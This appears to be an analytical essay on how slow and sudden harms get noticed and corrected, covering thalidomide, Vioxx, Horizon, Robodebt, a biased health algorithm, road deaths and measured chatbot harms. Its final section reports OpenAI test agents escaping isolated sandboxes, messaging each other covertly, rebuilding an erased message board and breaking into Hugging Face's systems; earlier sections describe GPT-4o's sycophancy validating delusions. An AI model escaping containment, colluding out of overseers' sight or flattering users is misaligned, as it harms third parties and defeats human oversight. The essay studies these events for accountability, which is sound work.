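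Even successful reforms after sudden disasters are hard to judge. Large oil spills from tankers have become far rarer since the Oil Pollution Act required new tankers to have double hulls, but they were already getting rarer worldwide before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so some of the later improvement would probably have happened anyway. The attacks of 2001 led to locked cockpit doors, which made it much harder for passengers to take over a plane. But in 2015 a locked door also kept a Germanwings captain out of the cockpit while his co-pilot flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people.

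The chatbot model uses an assumed one in four chance that a sudden event leads to a lasting fix. These studies cannot provide a better estimate because they count articles, grants and bills, not lasting fixes. A better estimate would require a list of disasters chosen before anyone knew the outcome, and a record of whether the same cause did harm again. Famous cases such as the Exxon Valdez are a poor sample because people remember them partly for the laws that followed.

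Natural disasters and gun violence may also be unusually hard to correct, because nobody can remove an earthquake fault and Americans disagree deeply about guns. The owner of a defective drug or computer program can repair or withdraw it, so correction might be more common after such products fail, whether the failure is sudden or is slow but successfully traced.

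## Cases of slow harm from medicines, software and roads

Companies can withdraw a drug and governments can switch off a computer program as soon as they decide to, but in the best-documented slow harms that decision took years. Often the longest delay came after someone already had evidence of the harm.

### Thalidomide and Vioxx

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness too, and it reached 46 countries under names including Contergan in Germany and Distaval in Britain. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a history of the drug, advertisements described it as completely safe until November 1961. If a woman took it at a certain stage of early pregnancy, it could stop the embryo's arms and legs from developing.

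Reports of malformed newborns appeared in 1959, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. By about 1960, doctors in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium were seeing many babies with phocomelia, a previously rare condition in which the hands grow directly from the shoulders. People considered causes such as genetics, pollution and nuclear radiation, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biography of an American doctor who investigated the outbreak. In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked the defects to thalidomide, and the Australian obstetrician William McBride independently reached the same conclusion. Its manufacturer, Grünenthal, withdrew the drug within two weeks of Lenz's warning. By then, thalidomide had injured some 10,000 children worldwide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects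 Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

In the chatbot model, a harm with almost no background rate stands out after a handful of cases. These birth defects stood out too, but their cause was hard to identify. A typical doctor saw only one or two affected babies, few countries kept a national register of birth defects, and a mother might not think to mention sleeping pills she had taken eight months earlier. Finding the cause required collecting many cases and asking every family about the same few weeks of pregnancy.

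A different side effect helped to keep thalidomide off the American market. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had abnormal sensations in their feet and then their hands after taking the drug for eight months to two years. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the FDA, saw the letter and asked the manufacturer for more evidence that it was safe. The FDA never approved the drug as a sedative, although American doctors gave samples to some patients.

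The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that no doctor could tell whether the drug had caused a particular one. Merck began selling it in the US in 1999. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. In October 2002, researchers at Vanderbilt University reported that people who took a high dose for more than five days were 70% more likely to develop coronary heart disease than people who did not take the drug (Worst Pills, Best Pills, *Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Linked to Increased Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, 2002). Merck kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, when a trial comparing it with a placebo also showed a higher risk.

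Merck's own trials already contained strong evidence that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack. *Tips from Other Journals* summarizes a pooled analysis of Merck-sponsored trials in which 52 patients on Vioxx and 12 in the control groups had heart attacks. Vioxx multiplied the risk by between 1.04 and 2.93, depending on what the control group took.

Health insurers also had useful records. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, used data from the health plan Kaiser Permanente in California. Among patients who had taken Vioxx or a related painkiller, they found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease and compared each with four similar patients. The odds were 1.59 times as high with Vioxx as with celecoxib, the most common alternative. At high doses the ratio was 3.58, although the data fit anything from 1.27 to 10.11. They also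 found that naproxen did not protect the heart. The records covered painkiller use from 1999 to 2001, so they existed almost three years before Merck withdrew Vioxx.

Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US, and HealthDay (2005) reported that up to 40% of them may have been fatal. The estimate extrapolates from studies to the whole country, so it is much less certain than a count of patients. It works out to roughly 1,400 to 2,200 extra cases a month. About 1.2 million Americans a year were having heart attacks or dying of coronary disease, so the drug raised the national total by around 2%. By the formula in the chatbot model, an excess of that size would be detectable in about two weeks if the background rate were steady. But deaths from heart disease were falling by several percent a year for other reasons,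 and nobody could have seen a 2% rise against that trend without knowing who took Vioxx.

Once researchers identified the causes, both harms led to new laws. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it, and in 2007 it told the FDA to build a system for monitoring drugs through insurance and medical records. A slow harm can prompt reform much as a sudden disaster does, at least when people can identify the product and the company responsible. Thalidomide was also unusually vivid for a harm that took four years, because there were photographs of injured children.

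### Horizon

Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system for branch accounts, in September 1999. Postmasters, most of them self-employed, ran the majority of branches, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money. Bugs in Horizon could make money seem to be missing when it was not. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew this before the system reached any branch.

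Postmasters began to complain about Horizon almost immediately. The Post Office insisted that the data was reliable, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted people in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Other authorities brought cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon data. About 10,000 people can claim compensation, including many who repaid money they had never lost. Thirteen families believe the false shortfalls led a relative to suicide. The inquiry did not have the evidence to decide, but it considers this a real possibility.

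Each postmaster could see only their own branch's accounts, and many later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. Those who fought back did so alone. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained everything you need to know* describes a case in which an expert found problems with Horizon, and the Post Office paid the postmistress to settle and made her sign a non-disclosure agreement. Around the same time, the Post Office spent more than £300,000 on a court case against Lee Castleton, who blamed the computer for a £35,000 shortfall. He lost and went bankrupt.

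Horizon took more than two years to install, and throughout that time some branches had it while others were still waiting. The Post Office could have used its own records to check whether shortfalls rose in each group of branches as the system arrived. If they did, Horizon would have been a much more likely explanation than a wave of theft.

A lawsuit ended the denials. Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, about 555 of them sued together, and in 2019 a judge accepted their main arguments. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that the Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Most of the convictions stood for another four years. In January 2024 more than ten million people watched a television drama about the case, and that May Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions. The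 police set up a national investigation the same month. They hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, though Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that a staff shortage could delay this by up to five years.

The chair of the Post Office said in a statement that the scandal "is not one event" and that many people had made harmful choices over two decades (Post Office, 2025). The drama gave the public something closer to a single event. It added little to what the judge had established in 2019, which suggests that the scandal had since lacked attention rather than evidence.

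### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did harm faster than Horizon and attracted objections sooner, but it lasted about four years. The Department of Human Services began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The department took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging would give an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no work, and the department would demand some of the benefits back.

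Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages this way would be unlawful without a change in legislation. In 2016 the department automated the process, and the number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Public criticism was heavy by the end of that year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry. The government kept going until November 2019, so almost all of the delay came after people knew about the harm.

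Officials could treat each complaint as one person's dispute about one debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal them to a level where a ruling would have applied to everyone, so the department could lose case after case and keep using the same method on everyone else. The scheme ended only when a woman brought a case in the Federal Court and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

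The minister Bill Shorten put the alleged debts at A$1.76 billion, against some 526,000 people (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Some mothers told the inquiry that their children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

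In the formula d × L, Robodebt had a high rate of harm, a long response lag and almost no hidden period. Better monitoring would have done little to shorten the lag. The scheme was a budget measure that promised savings, and the people it harmed were mostly poor.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Victims of Horizon and Robodebt at least knew that something had happened to them, but some harms are hidden even from the people who suffer them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that many American health systems used to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and a patient who narrowly missed the cutoff had no way to know that someone healthier had got in.

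The developer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs for the following year, as a substitute for how sick the patient was. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less to treat than equally sick White patients, probably because of poorer access to care and differences in treatment. The algorithm therefore scored Black patients as healthier than they were, although it did not use race as an input.

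Obermeyer's team had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The usual check would not have revealed the problem, because developers tested such algorithms by how well they predicted costs, and at any given score the two groups cost roughly the same. Doctors made the final decisions for many patients, but they did not catch it either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would have been 18.3% if doctors had simply followed the scores. Each doctor saw one patient at a time, as the thalidomide doctors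 had.

The company that made the algorithm had the data to find the bias. When the researchers contacted it, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. The researchers then changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, and one measure of the bias fell by 84%. They hoped the company would include this change in a later version.

Nobody has counted how many people were worse off. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the software covered 70 million patients a year, but only a small minority at any health system would have been near the cutoff. The study did not measure what they lost by missing the program. If the excluded patients had slightly more strokes or hospital stays, those would have looked like ordinary illness. Outsiders found the bias only because they got access to both the scores and data on the patients'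 later health.

### Road deaths

The US has greatly reduced road deaths, a diffuse harm, without any one disaster prompting the change. About 5.5 Americans died for every 100 million miles driven in 1966, compared with about 1.3 in 2023. Annual deaths fell from around 51,000 to 41,000 while people drove about three and a half times as far. At the 1966 rate, the driving done in 2023 would have killed nearly 180,000 people.

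Congress passed the main federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, after a scandal rather than a single deadly crash. Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous car designs, and senators learned that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. Since 1975, the federal road safety agency has recorded every fatal crash on public roads, including the vehicles involved, the time of day and whether the victims wore seat belts.

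Crash records have helped officials find harms that no single crash would reveal. In the 1990s, investigators noticed that airbags were killing some people, many of them children, in minor collisions, even though airbags saved far more lives overall. Regulators let manufacturers install less forceful airbags and told parents to put children in the back seat, and such deaths became rare in newer cars.

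Counting deaths explains only part of the improvement. The death rate had fallen for decades before 1966, although it had stopped falling by the early 1960s, and later improvements also came from better roads, better emergency care and stricter attitudes to drunk driving. Counting also does not guarantee a response. The number of pedestrians killed rose by about 80% between 2009 and 2022, even though the statistics were public. Some defects also stayed hidden in the totals. A faulty ignition switch in several General Motors cars could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. The company's engineers knew about problems with the switch for a decade before the cars were recalled in 2014, and a compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths.

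Road deaths are also unusually easy to count, because police come to the scene and hardly anyone doubts that a crash killed the person in the wreckage. The heart attacks that Vioxx caused were harder to count because they were mixed in with heart attacks that would have happened anyway. The cause of a particular crash can still be hard to see, which is how the faulty ignition switch went unnoticed. The road example therefore gives good reason to think that steady counting can control a slow harm when each case is recognizable, but much less reason to think so when the cases resemble ordinary misfortune.

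### The cases compared

The third column gives the earliest date at which someone had evidence that deserved investigation.

| Case | Began | First evidence | Stopped | People harmed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1957 | By 1959, reports of malformed babies | November 1961 in West Germany, later elsewhere | About 10,000 children | Doctors who compared cases |
| Vioxx | 1999 | 2000, a clinical trial | September 2004 | 88,000 to 140,000 extra US cases of heart disease (estimate) | A trial against a placebo |
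| Horizon | 1999 | Before the 1999 launch | 2013 for Post Office prosecutions | About 1,000 convicted, 10,000 eligible for compensation | A group lawsuit, then a TV drama |
| Robodebt | 2015 | 2014, legal advice | November 2019 | About 526,000 people with alleged debts | A court case |
| Health-risk algorithm | By 2013 | In company data, unexamined | Researchers tested a fix in 2019 | Unknown | Outside researchers |

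Vioxx stayed on sale for about four years after the first evidence of harm, and the Horizon prosecutions went on for about thirteen years. In the known cases, the larger problem was that someone with authority over the product had a reason to doubt or ignore the evidence, whereas in the model it is usually the time a slow harm stays hidden.

This may be partly a result of which cases become known. A slow harm that nobody ever traced cannot appear in the table, and some probably exist. Vioxx came fairly close to being one. Graham's team had 8,143 cases of heart disease, but at the standard dose their range for the odds ratio started at 0.99, so the data did not quite rule out that the drug added no risk. A drug half as dangerous could easily have stayed on sale until its patent ran out. A list of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how long harms can stay hidden.

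Scandals are also a biased sample of the harms that people do discover. A company that finds a fault in its software and fixes it within a month seldom attracts a public inquiry, so famous cases tend to be those with the longest delays. For a broader sample of medicines, Igho Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) reviewed 462 that companies or regulators withdrew because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. Half of the withdrawals came within six years of the first report of harm and a quarter within one year, but another quarter took fifteen years or more. The review leaves out drugs whose makers dealt with a problem by changing the dose or the warning label, so the typical response to a side effect is probably quicker. Still, Vioxx was withdrawn sooner after the first evidence of harm than most of the drugs in the review.

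## Diffuse harms measured in AI systems already in use

Chatbot companies have records of how people use their products but seldom learn how a user's life went afterward. Doctors who first suspected thalidomide had the opposite problem, since they could see the injured children but had to work out what the mothers had taken. The companies' servers store what each user asked and what the chatbot answered, and many people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their state of mind. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measurements from these records.

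### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript whether the user's beliefs or actions changed.

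To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model first discarded those that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion, for example, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. The larger model also rated four conditions that might make matters worse, including how vulnerable the user seemed.

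About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's idea of reality, the most common of the three severe problems. The other two each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, though Claude may have had nothing to do with the user's condition.

Sharma and colleagues calculated that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day had the same rates as Claude, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential to distort the user's perception of reality and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. They consider 100 million a conservative number for a large chatbot. But other chatbots' users and behavior may differ from Claude's, which could change the rates. The estimates are also for conversations rather than people, and one troubled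 person may have dozens of them.

The percentages make the ratings look more precise than they are. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. A conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would pass that check, but the share of severe conversations depends on that distinction. The small model also wrongly discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not a definitive rate.

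Some users did seem to have been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator or ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their values, often by sending a message Claude wrote, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues regard both figures as lower bounds, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

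The rates also vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe signs appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. If programmers started using Claude more, the overall rate would fall even without any improvement in conversations about relationships.

A company with such records could notice a worsening chatbot quickly. A sample of 1.5 million conversations contains about 1,140 with severe potential to distort reality, so a rise of about 13% from one such sample to the next would be more than three standard deviations. In the chatbot model, the excess was hard to find among hospital cases with other causes, but here the researchers counted what the chatbot itself did. They could not count how many people were harmed, and because they examined each conversation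 separately, they would miss a change that took place over a hundred ordinary ones.

### A rise over one year

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not rate those from a year earlier. Instead, they sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps for longer. The sample runs from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

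The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The same model rated every month's conversations with the same instructions, so the rise cannot be due to a drift in reviewers' standards, like the shift in people's idea of blue in Levari's experiments.

Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the rise. Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before the sharpest increase, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Conversations about the riskiest subjects also became more common, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people with ordinary complaints may have stopped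 leaving ratings, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

Keeping a sample of ordinary conversations long term would remove the last of these doubts. Without one, a company checking whether its chatbot is slowly getting worse has to rely on feedback from the minority of users who press a button.

### Why users' approval is a poor alarm

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. This was true of all three problems, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

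Approval was above average even when a user had apparently adopted a false belief. It fell well below average only when users had acted or made moral judgments against their own values, and many of those users had said they regretted it. Ratings therefore reflect a harm once the user recognizes it, but a user who has come to believe a conspiracy theory is likely to be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it.

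A company that watches for falling user approval could see approval rise as this kind of harm spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users approve of 80% of ordinary conversations and 85% of harmful ones. If harmful conversations grow from 2% to 8% of the total, overall approval rises from 80.1% to 80.4%.

The evidence is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program used to train chatbots by predicting which answers people will like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers the preference model rated highest. These were about as disempowering as the answers overall. Anthropic's training signal did not seem to make the problem much worse, but it did not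 correct it.

### The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days of flattery probably did most of them little harm, but some may have been in crisis.

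The warning signs before the launch were weak. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. The company thinks this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that several changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together.

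OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By then there had been widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

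The harm was spread over a huge number of people and was small for most of them, but it began suddenly. Regular users could compare the chatbot with the version they had used a few days earlier, and everyone saw the change at about the same time. If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery over a year of small updates, each step might have passed unnoticed, though nobody has tested this. It also helped that the worst answers were absurd enough to share online, and that OpenAI could go back to a working earlier version, whereas Vioxx patients needed a different drug.

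GPT-4o's later history gives some support to the idea that the abruptness mattered. OpenAI took four days to begin reversing the sudden increase in sycophancy, but the restored version, which still flattered people, remained ChatGPT's default for months, until August 2025. OpenAI says that its replacement, GPT-5, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes an October 2026 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that connected at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting in 2025 with long ChatGPT conversations. Other models were involved in some of the cases, and the connection does not show that a chatbot caused any of them.

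### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

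These shares can't simply be added, because one person can show more than one kind of sign. The weekly share of users with at least one sign could be as low as 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, or as high as 0.37%, if they don't overlap. The yearly share is even less certain. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, they would be 0.15% of users over the year, but if they were different people each week, the share would approach 8%.

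OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a great deal. Its detection system has to accept some false alarms to find most of the real cases. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users who had no symptoms of psychosis or mania, those false alarms would amount to about 0.05% of all users, which is most of a raw count of 0.07%.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). That August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) estimated that 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. The estimate applied a percentage from October 2025 to a newer number of users, although OpenAI had changed its models in the meantime.

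In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teens spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average like this is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who in the four-week trial were also the loneliest. On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen test accounts it had set up as teenagers. When these accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT often alerted the parents late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

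### More use and less harm per use

The total harm from a product can grow because the product is becoming more dangerous or because more people are using it. Road safety officials separate these causes by dividing deaths by miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* does something similar for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. It compares 2024 with 2025 by counting both the conversations in which people sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them.

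Nobody publishes either number, so the researchers estimated both from partial sources. They used ChatGPT's user numbers, the American share of its users and its share of all chatbot traffic to estimate that weekly American chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had such a conversation each week, as OpenAI had found for ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that chatbots responded badly 60% of the time through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

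| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by two-thirds |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

The estimated total harm from chatbots rose while harm per conversation fell, so whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous depends on which measure is used. The larger-total claim concerns total harm, and by that standard 2025 was worse. The researchers classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm. Allowing for errors in their estimates, they put the probability of this classification at 58.6% and the probability that harm per conversation was also rising at 9.8%. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

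News reports would have made the scale look much smaller. After removing duplicates and general articles from one public database of AI incidents, the researchers found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025, in which they counted four instances of harm. Most bad responses are private, and presumably few lead to an event a journalist would hear about.

The yearly totals also don't show how much the monthly numbers changed within 2025. On the framework's own assumptions, bad responses would have peaked at roughly 600,000 a month in July, then fallen to about 125,000 a month by December, even though use kept growing. The December figure is close to the one for January 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots. If the inputs are right, most of the harm in 2025 came before OpenAI changed its default model. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within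 one period.

But the failure rates behind these totals come from tests that OpenAI made deliberately hard, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that errors in such tests do not represent average use. The true number of bad responses was probably much lower in both years. If it was a tenth as high in each, the total would still have risen by two-thirds, from 240,000 to 400,000. The trend is therefore more reliable than the totals, unless OpenAI's models improved more on the hard tests than in ordinary conversations. OpenAI did estimate a 65% fall in undesirable responses about self-harm in real use, which is at least consistent with the improvement on the tests.

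The framework also applies the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published only once, to every month of both years. So the estimated number of conversations rises only because the number of users does. If chatbots were making a larger share of their users suicidal, the estimate would miss it. It would also miss any increase in how much each person talks to chatbots, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time.

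### What would have happened without a chatbot

None of these figures measures how many people would have been in distress anyway. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. If each of them stayed in that state for five or six weeks and told ChatGPT about it every week, 0.15% of users would show signs of suicidal planning in any given week, even if the chatbot had caused none of it. The survey's population differs from ChatGPT's users, so this does not show that the chatbot is harmless, only that OpenAI's percentage is compatible with no effect.

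The cause can run in either direction, and a single case seldom settles which. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had described her suffering to a ChatGPT persona that she used as a therapist. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how serious it was, and her family learned about the conversations only months after her death, when the friend looked at her laptop. The chatbot may have made it easier for her to hide her condition from people who could have helped. She may also have hidden it anyway, and confided in a chatbot because she could not face telling a person. Even the transcript of nearly 1,800 pages cannot show what she would have done without the chatbot.

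Chatbots may also prevent some harm. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that about 18% of American adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2023, and that 40% of those received no treatment. For about one adolescent in fourteen, the alternative to talking to a chatbot about depression may be talking to nobody. The framework's researchers say that a full analysis would subtract the harm that chatbots avert, but they had no data to do this. The benefit may not be large, since two randomized trials that Sharma and colleagues cite found no discernible long-term improvement in users' well-being.

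Outsiders cannot do much about these gaps, because the companies hold the conversations. A company could learn more from experiments it already runs. OpenAI gives new versions of ChatGPT to a small group of users before releasing them to everyone. It could keep some of those groups on a different version from other users for a year and ask both sets, with their consent, about their health and relationships at the start and end. That would measure slow harms that thumbs-up ratings miss, at least when one version does more harm than the other. Finding a harm common to both versions would require a comparison with people who did not use a chatbot at all.

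## Sudden AI incidents and what followed them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps. Nobody had directed these agents to attack another company. The date and source of the break-in are known, and both companies published accounts of it, so it is a good test of the claim that sudden incidents lead to correction.

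### The break-in and the weeks before it

OpenAI had switched off some of its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and get online, and some searched other companies' systems for answers to their tests. An outside assessment found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

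The direct harm was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data. But the agents also obtained login credentials and control of some servers, and someone who wanted to do damage could have done much more harm with the same access.

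The trouble had started two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent left a note during a training run asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On July 4, the agents used an internal service so heavily that it crashed. Security staff closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders in charge did not realize that agents had been using the service to communicate, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board.

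The July 4 crash was also sudden, and the repair that followed lasted a few days at most. As with Horizon, some employees had evidence of the problem well before the people in charge acted on it. The Axios headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is a fair summary.

There was also a slow trend behind the sudden break-in. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had helped produce the main model involved, and found that agents had probed the limits of their test environment more and more often during the run and had increasingly messaged one another without permission. Training had rewarded some of the probing, which may have encouraged it. OpenAI measured these trends only after the break-in, with monitoring programs it had adjusted to look for the behavior. A weekly count of unauthorized messages might have alerted the company in May or June.

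### What the incident caused

| Date in 2026 | Response | Did the incident cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Yes |
| July 21 | OpenAI said its models were responsible | Yes |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced new safeguards and a two-week training pause | Partly |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside researchers published reports | Yes |
| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry | Mostly |
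| September 29 | Six companies signed a White House accord | Probably in part |
| November 16 | California sued OpenAI | Mostly |

During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and had not restarted it by August 26. But *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), quotes OpenAI representatives as saying the new safeguards were not a direct response to the incident. They attributed the safeguards partly to the hacking abilities of Astra, the company's next model. On August 26, OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra as reasons. Astra might have led to similar safeguards even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

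OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Three of their researchers spent six days at the company, and METR accepted no payment. Their 91-page report covered only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It therefore could not establish when the company first knew its agents were misbehaving, or whether someone could have stopped them in May.

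Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his inquiry 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure but only two weeks after the outside report, which he cited at length. He seems to have reacted less to the break-in itself than to the report's indication that hundreds of agents could work together without permission. According to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, lawmakers also seemed to be responding that week to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused both companies of putting competition ahead of safety.

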